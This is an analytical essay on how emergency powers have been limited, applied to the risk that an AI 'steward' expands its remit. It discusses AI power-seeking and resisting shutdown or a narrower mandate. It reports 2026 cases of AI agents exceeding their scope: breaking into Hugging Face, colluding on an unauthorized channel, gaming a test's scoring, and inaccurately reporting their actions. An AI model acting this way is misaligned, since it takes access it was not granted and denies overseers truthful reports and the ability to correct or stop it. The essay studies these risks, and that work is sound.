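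In 1983, the Supreme Court removed Congress's power to end a national emergency without sending the resolution to the president. The case, *INS v. Chadha*, began when the House of Representatives voted to overrule an immigration judge who had let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country. The court held that Congress could change people's legal rights only by passing a bill and sending it to the president. Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to match in 1985, so a president can now veto a resolution to end his emergency.

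The difference mattered in 2019, after Trump declared an emergency to get money for a wall on the Mexican border. Both houses voted to end it, by 245 to 182 and 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House's 248 to 181 vote to override him fell 38 votes short of two thirds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). Under the original rules, the first votes would have ended the emergency that March. But some Republicans may have voted to end it only because they expected a veto, so those votes might have been closer if they had been final.

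Congress has made little use of the powers it still has. The act requires each house to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency. A Senate committee reviewed the Iran emergency twice in 1980 under Frank Church, who had helped design the act. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of another such discussion until 2005. The House has also blocked votes by suspending the act's deadlines. In March 2025 it decided that no day in the rest of that year's session would count as a calendar day for resolutions against the emergencies behind Trump's first tariffs. The fifteen days a committee had to act on those resolutions therefore could not run out during that session.

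By February 2025 members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end an emergency, and one had become law. It ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, a month before President Biden planned to end it himself. Some of the others failed in Congress, without a veto. In July 2023 the House refused to end any of five old emergencies that support sanctions. It voted 394 to 26 to keep the Iraq emergency, nine years after Obama ended the protection that first justified it. Most members presumably wanted to keep the sanctions and did not mind that their legal basis was an emergency.

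In February 2026 the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada, a rebuke the Associated Press (2026) called "largely symbolic". The Senate had passed a similar resolution by 51 to 48 in April 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Neither majority was close to the two thirds needed to override a veto.

Senator Mike Lee's Article One Act would make emergencies end by default. A June 2026 text of the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) requires Congress to approve each renewal by joint resolution. This avoids the problem the court created in 1983, because a president who wants to keep an emergency will sign the resolution that extends it. But as *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) points out, Trump would almost certainly veto any bill that reduced his powers.

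Under Article 77 of South Korea's constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of all members of the National Assembly requests it. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, and a military decree then banned all political activity, including the assembly's. At about 1 a.m., 190 of the 300 members met and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it at about 4:30 a.m.

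For this to work, at least 151 members had to get into the building while police closed its gates and soldiers arrived by helicopter. Some members, including the speaker, climbed over the fence. Staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers, and a large crowd gathered outside. A commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag members out of the chamber, which Yoon denied. The troops did not drag any members out. The opposition held well over half the seats and could have ended martial law alone, but 18 members of Yoon's party voted with it. In April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office.

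South Korea's constitution had a similar rule in May 1980, when the assembly was about to meet to discuss ending martial law. General Chun Doo-hwan's troops blocked the building, the members never voted, and martial law lasted until January 1981. The main difference in 2024 was that the country had been a democracy for decades and many of the soldiers were unwilling to use force against its parliament.

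### Courts

Courts have been much more willing to limit what a government does in an emergency than to rule that no emergency exists. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit and imposed tariffs on most imports. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency. No president had used it for tariffs before. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them.

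The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains why the Court held that the power to "regulate" imports does not include tariffs. The clause contains nine verbs, and none of the other eight, which include "investigate", "block" and "prohibit", lets a president raise revenue. The majority inferred that Congress would have mentioned tariffs if it had meant to allow them. The dissenters thought a tariff was an ordinary way of regulating imports.

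The decision did not depend on whether the drug trade or the trade deficit was really an emergency. Trump ended the tariffs the same day, but within hours he had imposed replacements under another law, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. That law caps such tariffs at 15 percent and 150 days unless Congress extends them. A month later, he also renewed the emergency over the trade deficit. Lower courts had ruled against the original tariffs but suspended their decisions during the appeals, and by the time the appeals ended, the government had collected more than $130 billion.

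Judges can enforce only the limits that a statute contains. Diamond counts nearly 100 provisions that a president can use just by declaring an emergency. One of them, in the Defense Production Act, removes the restrictions on how a president directs investment in industry. In January 2025, Trump declared an emergency over insufficient energy, and he then used this provision, although his administration was also trying to stop new wind farms. Diamond wants judges to examine more closely whether a president's stated reason is genuine, and some already do. A judge Trump had appointed blocked him from taking control of National Guard troops in Oregon because his assessment was "simply untethered to facts".

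The European Court of Human Rights gives governments a wide "margin of appreciation", or room for their own judgement, in deciding whether an emergency exists, because it reasons that they know more about the danger than foreign judges do. Rulings that no emergency existed are very rare and have had little practical effect. In 1969 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined cases before the court did, found that the colonels who had seized power in Greece had not faced an emergency. The colonels withdrew from the Council of Europe, the court's parent organization, and the dictatorship lasted until 1974. In 2021 the court decided that protests in Armenia had not threatened the life of the nation, but the 20-day emergency had ended 13 years earlier.

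The court checks the measures themselves more closely. In 1988 it ruled that Britain had violated the convention by holding terrorism suspects for more than four days without bringing them before a judge. Britain then declared a derogation to keep the power, and the court accepted this in 1993. But in 1996 it ruled against Turkey for holding a suspect for at least 14 days without bringing him before a judge, even though the court agreed that there was an emergency in south-east Turkey.

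Britain's highest court made the same distinction in 2004. After the attacks of September 2001, Parliament had let the home secretary imprison foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. Only one of the nine judges denied that there was an emergency, but eight ruled against the detentions, mainly because the law did not apply to British citizens who were just as dangerous. The judges could declare the law incompatible with human rights but could not strike it down. The government might have ignored the ruling, but the power was due to expire in March 2005 unless Parliament voted to renew it. The government replaced detention with *control orders*, which restricted where suspects could go and whom they could meet, and which applied to citizens as well.

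### Rules written in advance

West Germany added emergency provisions to its constitution in 1968, after large protests by people who remembered how Hitler's government had used Article 48. Declaring a *state of defence*, which covers armed attack, requires a two-thirds majority in parliament and the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the states. If parliament cannot meet, a committee of members from both chambers takes its place. The committee cannot amend the constitution, and its laws expire no later than six months after the state of defence ends. During a state of defence, nobody can dissolve parliament, as Hindenburg did in 1930, or interfere with the Constitutional Court's work. Parliament can end the state of defence with the Bundesrat's consent, as Johnson notes, and does not need a two-thirds majority.

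Each of these rules addresses a failure of the Weimar constitution, but no German government has declared a state of defence, so they remain untested. In the pandemic Germany used an ordinary statute instead. Parliament declared an "epidemic situation of national scope" in March 2020, which let the health minister issue orders that departed from other laws. From 2021 the declaration lapsed unless parliament renewed it every three months. After the election that September, the parties forming the new government passed a law that kept some of the powers, then let the declaration lapse on 25 November, although infections were at a record high.

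Several American states tightened their rules on emergency powers because of the pandemic. In June 2020 Pennsylvania's Republican-controlled legislature voted to end the COVID-19 emergency declared by Governor Tom Wolf, a Democrat. The state's Supreme Court ruled that Wolf could veto the resolution, reasoning much as the US Supreme Court had in 1983. The legislature then proposed state constitutional amendments, which do not need the governor's signature, and voters approved them in May 2021. An emergency now ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and a simple majority of the legislature can end it sooner.

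Pennsylvania's legislature ended the COVID-19 emergency within weeks. That August it declined to extend an opioid emergency that Governor Wolf had renewed every 90 days since January 2018, although overdoses were still killing thousands of people a year. A strict time limit can therefore end an emergency before the danger has passed. Whether that does harm depends on what the powers were achieving, and after more than three years the state could have put any useful ones into ordinary law.

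In Kentucky, legislators overrode the governor's veto in 2021 to limit many of his emergency orders to 30 days, and the state's highest court let the law take effect. When he had to ask for more time that September, they extended the state of emergency but ended the requirement to wear masks in schools. Most renewal votes elsewhere have covered all the powers at once, which makes it harder to drop the ones that no longer seem necessary. But Kentucky's legislature and governor belonged to opposing parties, and the law has not yet been tested on a governor whose own party controls the legislature.

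### Whether a limit can enforce itself

An expiry date comes closest to enforcing itself when the holder of the power cannot extend it alone. Section 215, Germany's epidemic declaration and Pennsylvania's opioid emergency all expired without anyone having to win a vote to end them, though officials still had to comply.

The other limits worked only when an independent body was able and willing to use them. In 2019 Congress was willing to end the border emergency but could not override a veto, and in 1980 South Korea's assembly could not enter its building. Britain's Parliament could have ended the terrorism act in any year from 1975, but the majority never wanted to.

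Legislators can in advance give a body the power to check the executive, by letting it act without the president's signature, as in South Korea, or by protecting it from dissolution, as in Germany. It is harder to ensure that the body will use that power. In Seoul, Pennsylvania and Kentucky, most of the votes against the executive came from rival parties, which had too few seats to do the same in Hungary under Orbán. Independence can also come from secure tenure. In the tariff ruling, three of the six justices in the majority were Republican appointees, including two chosen by Trump, who could not punish them by removing them because they hold office for life.

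Anyone drafting a mandate for an AI steward could copy two of these limits, expiry by default and a vote that takes effect without anyone else's signature. Those voting would still fear being blamed if they let the mandate lapse and a catastrophe followed. Ackerman's proposal to require a larger majority for each successive renewal is meant to reduce this problem, but no country has adopted his full scheme.

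## Whether an AI steward would have reasons to expand its remit

Many legal limits on emergency powers exist to restrain officials who fear blame, want larger budgets and have careers to protect. Some of the human causes of mission creep could persist in an AI steward even though it would have no career, either through the way developers train it or through the people who direct it. It might also have reasons of its own to seek more power.

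### Human motives in a machine

An AI steward would not be paid or promoted. It would also have no job to lose when its task ended, so unlike the March of Dimes after the polio vaccine, it would not need to look for a new cause. The people who ran the steward would still have these motives to expand its remit.

Fear of blame would disappear too, but training could produce something similar. Developers shape an AI system partly by rewarding some results and penalizing others. Suppose they penalized a missed attack 1,000 times as heavily as a false alarm. To minimize its expected penalty, the steward would have to act against anyone with more than a 1 in 1,001 chance of being an attacker. Near that threshold, it would stop about 1,000 innocent people for every real plotter. That ratio might be defensible if the attack were an engineered plague. But the developers would have to choose the penalties,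 and the public would blame them much more for a missed plague than for false alarms, so their own fear of blame could lead them to penalize missed attacks more heavily.

Training might also distort an AI steward's view of the threat, as reading about terrorist plots all day can distort an analyst's. A system trained on thousands of suspicious laboratory orders and few ordinary ones could overestimate how common plots are. Developers can correct for this when they know the true rate, but nobody knows how many people are trying to end civilization.

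The people around the steward could still put its records to other uses, as Singapore's police tried to do with the contact-tracing data. Whether its remit grew would also depend heavily on who installed it. Goertzel suggests that either the most powerful governments could set up his nanny by cooperating more closely than they do now, or one party could install it "without asking everybody else's permission". A party willing to impose a steward on the world would probably have other uses for it. Cooperating governments would restrain one another, but each might want the steward to treat its own enemies as threats.

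Human employees can refuse orders or tell a newspaper. If thousands of copies of one AI model did the work instead, they might all misread the mandate in the same way and raise no objection.

### Omohundro's drives

A machine could also seek power simply because power would help it do its job. This is the idea behind *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources, influence and continued operation. AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an early version of this claim in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain *drives*, his term for tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted".

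*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk, uses a chess-playing robot to explain how one goal can lead to others. A robot can't play chess while switched off, so one that could foresee this would try to prevent it. It would also have a reason to take more energy and computing power, since these would help it play better, and nothing in its goal would make it care whom it hurt. It would protect the goal itself, because it would win less at chess if someone reprogrammed it to prefer another game. A goal and the ability to plan are enough to produce all this behavior without fear or greed.

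The same reasoning applies to a steward, which can't prevent plagues if it has been destroyed and can catch more plotters if it has more cameras. If a legislature voted to narrow the steward's mandate, the steward might correctly predict that the change would make a catastrophe slightly more likely. It would then have a reason to oppose the vote, even though its goal was still the one its makers wrote.

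*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a blog post by the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program searches only among chess moves. Its goal has no meaning outside the game, so more computing power would never lead it to think about the person who could switch it off. This is true of ordinary chess programs, including those that beat every human player. But it offers little reassurance about an AI steward, because the steward's makers would have to give it a detailed model of laboratories, governments and people, including the people who could turn it off.

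### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Omohundro's argument is informal, but Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved part of it mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a finite set of states. An agent moves between states by choosing actions, and each state gives it a reward. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards compared with earlier ones. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward possible.

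They define the power of a state *s* as follows:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V* is the largest total discounted reward an agent could collect starting from *s*, and *R* is the reward for being in *s* now. The formula subtracts *R* because the agent can no longer affect it. The average is over many possible goals, each a way of assigning rewards to states. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

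Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down can only stay where it is, so its power, meaning the average reward it can get, is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. Having more options therefore makes an agent better, on average, at achieving a goal that is not known in advance.

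The proof that most goals favour keeping options open works by swapping rewards. Suppose an agent will end up permanently in one of three states, one of which is shutdown, and the states have rewards of 5, 3 and 1 in some order. Shutdown gets the 5 in only two of the six possible orders, so in the other four an agent that cares about its long-run reward does better by avoiding shutdown. More generally, if one set of options contains a copy of another, every assignment of rewards that favours the smaller set has a counterpart that favours the larger one.

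Turner and colleagues showed that at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function favour avoiding shutdown in their sample environment. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised this lower bound to three quarters. They add that in Pac-Man, which has many more possible outcomes, dying immediately would be best under perhaps only one reward function in a million.

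The theorem covers agents that behave optimally in a finite, fully observable world. Trained AI systems rarely behave optimally in complicated environments, though Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to extend to such systems. "Most" goals means most rearrangements of the rewards, counted equally, whereas developers try to choose good goals. The proof also covers only keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

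### Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects recent versions of the argument. He separates three claims that people often conflate. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of agents would therefore pursue it. The third is that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control of its future. The argument that AI threatens humanity's existence needs the third claim. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

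He makes three objections to the use of Turner's theorem. First, the theorem is mainly about avoiding shutdown. That would matter if an AI system were already trying to take over, but it does not show that a system would try to.

Second, the result depends on representing shutdown as a single state. Thorstad imagines replacing it with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either developers can easily remove the danger by offering AI systems a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's many states are all much the same, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour.

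Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearranged versions of them. A man who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her learned that preference and didn't get it by chance. Giving him the options of blackmailing or murdering her would not make him more likely to harm her. Thorstad thinks a capable AI system could learn its values with similar reliability, even from imperfect training.

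These are good objections to predicting an AI system's behaviour by counting possible goals. Thorstad argues only that the leading arguments fail to establish the third claim, and leaves open whether it is true. His conclusion is also less reassuring about mission creep, because a steward meant to track people building weapons could exceed its mandate by also tracking burglars, long before humanity lost control of its future.

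An AI steward's makers would give it a known task that requires power over people. The requirements of that task therefore matter more than whether most possible goals would give an AI reason to seek power.

### What kind of power a steward would seek

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) studies agents that maximize *expected utility*, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. He finds some truth in instrumental convergence. But agents with different goals seek different kinds of power, and he proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

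His proof compares two options. With ten possible outcomes, for example, an agent could either rule out one, leaving each of the other nine with a chance of 1/9, or raise the chance of one to 3/12, leaving each of the others with 1/12. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and the tenth at 0 should rule out the tenth, which gives it an expected value of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that values only one outcome should raise its chance, because 3/12 is more than 1/9.

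A steward confined to preventing catastrophe would be like the agent that dislikes only one outcome. It would have little reason to decide who wins elections or what people believe unless these affected the danger, so Bostrom's hope that the limited purpose could leave much of life alone has some basis. But it would have a strong reason to seek the power to block things, and almost any part of life could slightly affect the chance of a catastrophe. For example, an election might bring in a government that wanted to close the surveillance system.

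Tarsney also explains why such an agent would seek information. If an expected-utility maximizer can get information without giving anything up, it can never expect to do worse by having it, because it can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway. So unless its makers gave it a reason to care about privacy, a steward would have no reason to decline another camera feed or database of medical records, and someone else would have to refuse it access.

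### Goertzel's reply

One of Goertzel's two answers to the fear that his AI nanny would seek more power was that power corrupts people but not intelligent systems in general. Omohundro largely agrees, since he expects AI systems to protect their original goals in all but a few odd cases. But Omohundro's chess robot causes trouble even though its goal never changes.

Goertzel also answered that Omohundro's arguments are "mainly evolutionary" and apply to an AI that competes with systems about as powerful as itself. The nanny would have no such rivals. Competition plays some part in Omohundro's argument, because he thinks markets and natural selection punish irrational behaviour. But he adds that a self-improving AI would look for its own weaknesses before anybody exploited them. The chess robot's reasons for avoiding the off switch and wanting more computers also involve no competitor.

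Tarsney's results make the absence of rivals look worse. He argues that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because an expected-utility maximizer with almost any goals would want the ability to bring about almost any outcome. In a world of many competing powers, seeking more power is risky and closes off other options, so instrumental convergence predicts much less about how an agent will behave. Goertzel's nanny, with its robots and worldwide surveillance, would be in the position where Tarsney thinks the argument is strongest.

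Goertzel could answer that the nanny would already have nearly all the power it needed. But it would still have to keep that power, and he wants to give it the goal of remaining smarter and more powerful than any human for 200 years. Every government or laboratory that grew stronger would then be a potential threat to its task.

### How much interference is enough

A small calculation shows how a steward with an open-ended goal might decide how far to go. The numbers are invented and only illustrate the reasoning. Let *x* be the amount of interference in people's lives, such as searches, surveillance and bans. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.01·e^(−*x*), so it is 1 percent with no interference, and each extra unit cuts what remains by about 63 percent. Each unit costs 1 per year, and a catastrophe costs *L*. The expected total cost for a year is:

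*x* + 0.01·*L*·e^(−*x*)

A small increase in interference is worthwhile as long as it prevents more expected harm than it causes. The two are equal when 0.01·*L*·e^(−*x*) = 1, so the best level is *x* = ln(0.01·*L*), where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Cost of a catastrophe (*L*) | Best level of interference (*x*) | Yearly risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million | 9.2 | 1 in 1 million |
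| 1 billion | 16.1 | 1 in 1 billion |

A defender of the steward could point out that when *L* becomes a thousand times larger, the best level rises by only 6.9 units, so even an enormous catastrophe does not justify unlimited interference. But this small rise depends on the assumption that interference reduces the risk very quickly. If the yearly risk were 0.01/(1 + *x*) instead, it would fall much more slowly, and the best levels for the three values of *L* would be about 2.2, 99 and 3,161.

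The result also depends on which harms the steward counts. If it counts no harm from interference, no finite level of interference is enough, because a little more always reduces the risk further. A steward whose only goal was to prevent catastrophe would ignore the harm done by searches and surveillance in this way. To prevent this, its makers would have to value privacy and freedom on the same scale as the deaths of billions of people. If they set that value too low, the steward would interfere more every year, and it could accurately describe all of this interference as preventing catastrophe.

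Under this calculation, the steward has no reason to stop interfering after a quiet year. The risk never reaches zero, and the best level of interference stays the same as long as the underlying danger does.

### A limit as a cost and as a hard constraint

Suppose the makers want to keep interference at or below 3 units, and they penalize the steward by a fixed amount for exceeding that limit. If *L* is 1 million, staying at 3 units leaves an expected total cost of about 501 a year, compared with about 10 at the best level of 9.2. The steward would therefore exceed the limit unless the penalty was more than about 491. If *L* is 1 billion, the penalty would have to be nearly 498,000. Whatever the fixed penalty, the steward will exceed the limit if it believes the catastrophe is bad enough.

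A *hard constraint* instead removes options from consideration. The steward would choose the best action that stays within 3 units, however large *L* is. International human rights law uses both kinds of limit, since a worse danger can justify tighter restrictions on movement but never torture.

The constraint leaves a higher yearly risk, about 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in a million. If a catastrophe seemed close, people who trusted the steward's estimates would have good reason to demand a higher limit, but the constraint would still have ensured that people decided whether to raise it.

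Hard constraints are also difficult to write. Almost any action has some tiny chance of going beyond the mandate, so a steward that accepted no such chance could do almost nothing. Its makers would have to decide how much risk to accept, and the steward would estimate that risk. A rule that covered only its own actions would also leave it free to persuade a police force to carry out a forbidden search. Omohundro predicts this kind of evasion from an AI whose makers try to stop it from improving itself. If they gave it a revulsion against changing its own code, it might build another program to do the work.

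His objection is strongest against a ban that conflicts with all the system's other goals. An agent whose goals included respect for the purpose of a limit would have no reason to look for a way around it. Tarsney considers agents with an intrinsic aversion to seeking power. He notes that, if we know nothing about an agent, this aversion seems no more likely than an attraction to power, so the possibility need not remove the overall tendency to seek it. But a steward's makers would choose its values deliberately, and the aversion would be very valuable if they could instil it reliably. Goertzel lists only "strong inhibitions", which could mean either a heavy penalty or a hard constraint.

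### AI agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

Events in 2026 provided some evidence of how AI systems treat such limits. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test of their hacking skills. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately had shared an unauthorized message board. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on the whole test, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheating (summarized in Greenblatt 2026).

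This partly fits Omohundro's argument, because the agents pursued a modest goal by taking access that nobody had given them. But copies of an AI model do not always act alike. One agent recognized that another was acting maliciously and decided not to take part, according to a passage that a reader quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

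The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) that METR had called for an investigation into whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. The cause matters because it affects how easily the behaviour could be prevented. If training rewarded the agents for getting results by any available means, different training might prevent a repetition. The behaviour would be harder to remove if it arose from the ability to plan.

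In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorized without checking with them, and it did not always report accurately what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was difficult to make a model push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope (Digital Trends, 2026, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*).

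Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises. The model completed an unauthorized attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* (2026). GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope and took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

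That result weakens one of Thorstad's arguments. He asked GPT-4o, an older model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving people tumours to speed up the research, and he took this as evidence that language models understand their instructions too well to follow them so harmfully. GPT-6 Astra also understood the limits, at least in some runs, but did not keep to them. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is therefore weak evidence of how it will act when it has tools and a task to finish.

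None of this shows that a steward would try to enlarge its mandate. The British tests took place in a simulation without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently if it realized the attacks were not real. The agents in these cases used forbidden means to finish tasks that people had given them, whereas a steward that went from preventing plagues to preventing burglary would be changing the task itself. Their assignments were short, and cheating on a test does not show a wish for lasting control. A steward's developers might train it much more carefully than a company trains a commercial product.

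In other ways a steward would be harder to keep within its limits. Its makers would want it to be persistent, because one that gave up easily would miss a determined plotter, but OpenAI found it difficult to combine persistence with respect for limits. Breaking into a stranger's computer was plainly outside the scope of OpenAI's agents, but it might be routine for a steward, so its overseers would have more trouble noticing when it had gone too far.

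A closer test would give an AI agent a long monitoring job with fixed access. Researchers could offer it more data than the job required, tell it that the danger had grown, and record whether it asked for more access or took it without asking.

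## What could make an AI steward stop

Even if a steward never sought a wider task, someone would have to decide when its task was over, and would have very little evidence for that decision.

### What quiet years can show

Suppose people think a danger is as likely to exist as not. If it exists and nobody guards against it, it has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance of a hundred quiet years is then 0.99^100, or about 0.37, if the danger exists, and 1 if it doesn't. After a hundred quiet years, the probability that the danger exists has fallen from 50 percent to:

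0.37 / (0.37 + 1) ≈ 0.27, or 27 percent

Reaching 5 percent would take about 290 quiet years. A steward slows this learning further, because a quiet year can mean either that there was no danger or that the steward stopped it.

| Share of catastrophes the steward prevents | Probability that the danger exists after 100 quiet years |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| Half | 38% |
| 90% | 47% |
| All | 50% |

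If the steward prevents every catastrophe, people can't learn from quiet years whether the threat still exists, because the years would be quiet either way. They could switch the steward off for a year as a test, but one quiet year would lower the probability that the threat exists only from 50 to 49.7 percent, and the test would have a 1 in 200 chance of ending in catastrophe.

The plots that the steward stopped would be better evidence of the danger, provided outsiders could examine the weapons it seized. But surveillance might deter people from plotting, so a lack of plots would not show that it was unnecessary. A new discovery could also change the danger suddenly.

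Overseers could learn more by testing defences, such as vaccines and air filters, in a laboratory while the steward is still running. A good enough defence would make the steward unnecessary. If no defence is possible, as Bostrom fears for some weapons, people could end the mandate only by accepting some risk in exchange for their freedom.

### When enforcement no longer needs people

Emergency rule by humans has ended because rivals, voters, judges or disobedient officials stopped it, or because the ruler died. Most of these checks depend on a ruler needing other people's help. Soldiers in Seoul in 2024 did not drag legislators out of the chamber, and Marcos left the Philippines after part of his army rebelled.

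Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the US Justice Department, argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that AI could remove a president's need for officials' cooperation. He thinks the main limit on presidents has been practical, because nearly three million federal employees can delay, misread or quietly resist an instruction. An AI system trained on a president's speeches and orders could check every memo against the president's wishes. LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* adds that officials have legal protection if they refuse to break the law and may face prosecution under a later president if they agree to, a risk that software doesn't face.

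Rozenshtein also claims that emergencies used to be limited because wars and crises ended, whereas AI attacks could be a permanent threat. This is less convincing, because American emergencies were outlasting their crises long before AI, while the loss of human cooperation is a newer problem.

Other checks would be weaker too. Voters could replace the government that supervised a steward, but the new government could stop it only if the steward obeyed or someone could cut its power. A court would have the same problem, and might not understand what it was judging. Rozenshtein borrows the law professor Ashley Deeks's term "double black box" for AI that nobody can explain and that national security secrecy hides. Rivals might be the weakest check, because a steward could treat anyone strong enough to stop it as a threat to its task.

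Some regimes have ended only after their ruler died. Spain held free elections less than two years after Francisco Franco died in 1975. Software does not age, and its operators can copy it. But it needs electricity, new chips and repairs, and the people who supply these could withhold them. Goertzel proposes connecting his AI nanny to robot factories, which might eventually remove that check too.

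The makers can decide how much of this dependence to keep. If the steward only identified threats and human police made the arrests, officers could still refuse. Rozenshtein suggests that such friction may help protect people from tyranny, but it also slows the response to threats. He imagines an American AI system that detects an intrusion into the electricity grid and disables foreign military networks within three minutes, before any officer hears of it. Human police could not act that fast, but they could often respond to a plot that takes weeks to prepare.

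### Expiry dates

An expiry date does not require anyone to prove that the danger has passed, but something must enforce it. The makers could build the steward's computers to require a new authorization code every month, and give the codes to a body the steward does not control. This would fail if the steward could obtain the codes or copy itself to other computers, so the makers would have to prevent both before switching the steward on.

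If the danger were real when the codes expired, a one-month gap would carry a risk of about 1 in 1,200, using the same 1 percent yearly figure. This assumes attackers strike at random times, but they could prepare for the gap if they knew the date. The powers could instead expire in stages, with home surveillance ending before checks on DNA orders.

Rozenshtein suggests ending presidential emergencies after 30 or 60 days unless they are renewed, but expects a president to veto such a law or interpret it narrowly. A steward's makers could avoid that problem by setting the limit before anyone held the power. They would still have to choose a useful period, because a date two centuries away, like Goertzel's, would not help anyone now alive.

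### Permission from several parties

Several independent bodies could each hold part of the code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, planned a similar safeguard in 2024 that would require several people to authorize access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces (Anthropic, 2026).

The number of bodies that must agree matters a great deal. Suppose five bodies vote each year, and each votes independently of the others. While the danger is real, each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly voting to stop. Once the danger has passed, fear of blame gives each an 80 percent chance of wrongly voting to continue. Both the figures and the independence of the votes are made up for this example.

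| Votes needed to continue | Chance of stopping while the danger is real | Chance of continuing after it has passed |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 23% | 33% |
| Any three | 0.1% | 94% |

Requiring all five bodies to agree to renew the steward's mandate makes the steward much easier to stop, but protection would lapse by mistake about once every four years. Requiring only three almost removes that risk, but the steward would then be renewed in most votes even after it was no longer needed. In practice the bodies would probably make the same mistakes, because they would all rely on the steward's reports. Bostrom's structured transparency has the same weakness. Giving each body its own investigators would help, as would a short grace period after a failed vote so the bodies could check for mistakes.

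### Separating the watcher from the enforcer

The makers could also build two systems, one to monitor threats and one to act on them. Either could halt the work by refusing to cooperate, somewhat as Roman magistrates could refuse to help a dictator.

This works only if the two systems judge independently. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately shared an unauthorized message board. Different developers, separate computers and a narrow, recorded channel between the two systems would make collusion harder. If one system failed or wrongly refused during a real attack, the other could not protect anyone alone, so governments would need to keep ordinary police and laboratories ready.

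### Corrigibility

These limits would be easier to enforce if the steward did not resist them. An AI system is *corrigible* if it accepts correction, restriction and shutdown by its overseers. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists the conditions for corrigibility that Nate Soares and colleagues set in 2015. A corrigible system tolerates or helps attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes.

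The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that, under six assumptions, it is difficult to design an agent that won't interfere with its shutdown button. The agent will try to prevent or cause the press, depending on whether it prefers what it expects to happen without the press or after it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results and not about whether it has tampered with the button.

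Thorstad answers with the example of his dog, who picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog would rather eat it, but his preference changes once his owner objects. A steward could likewise prefer to continue until someone with authority told it to stop. This helps only if the steward receives the order. A dog can learn to stay out of earshot, and a steward could similarly prevent the order from reaching it, so it would have to be as unwilling to do that as to disobey.

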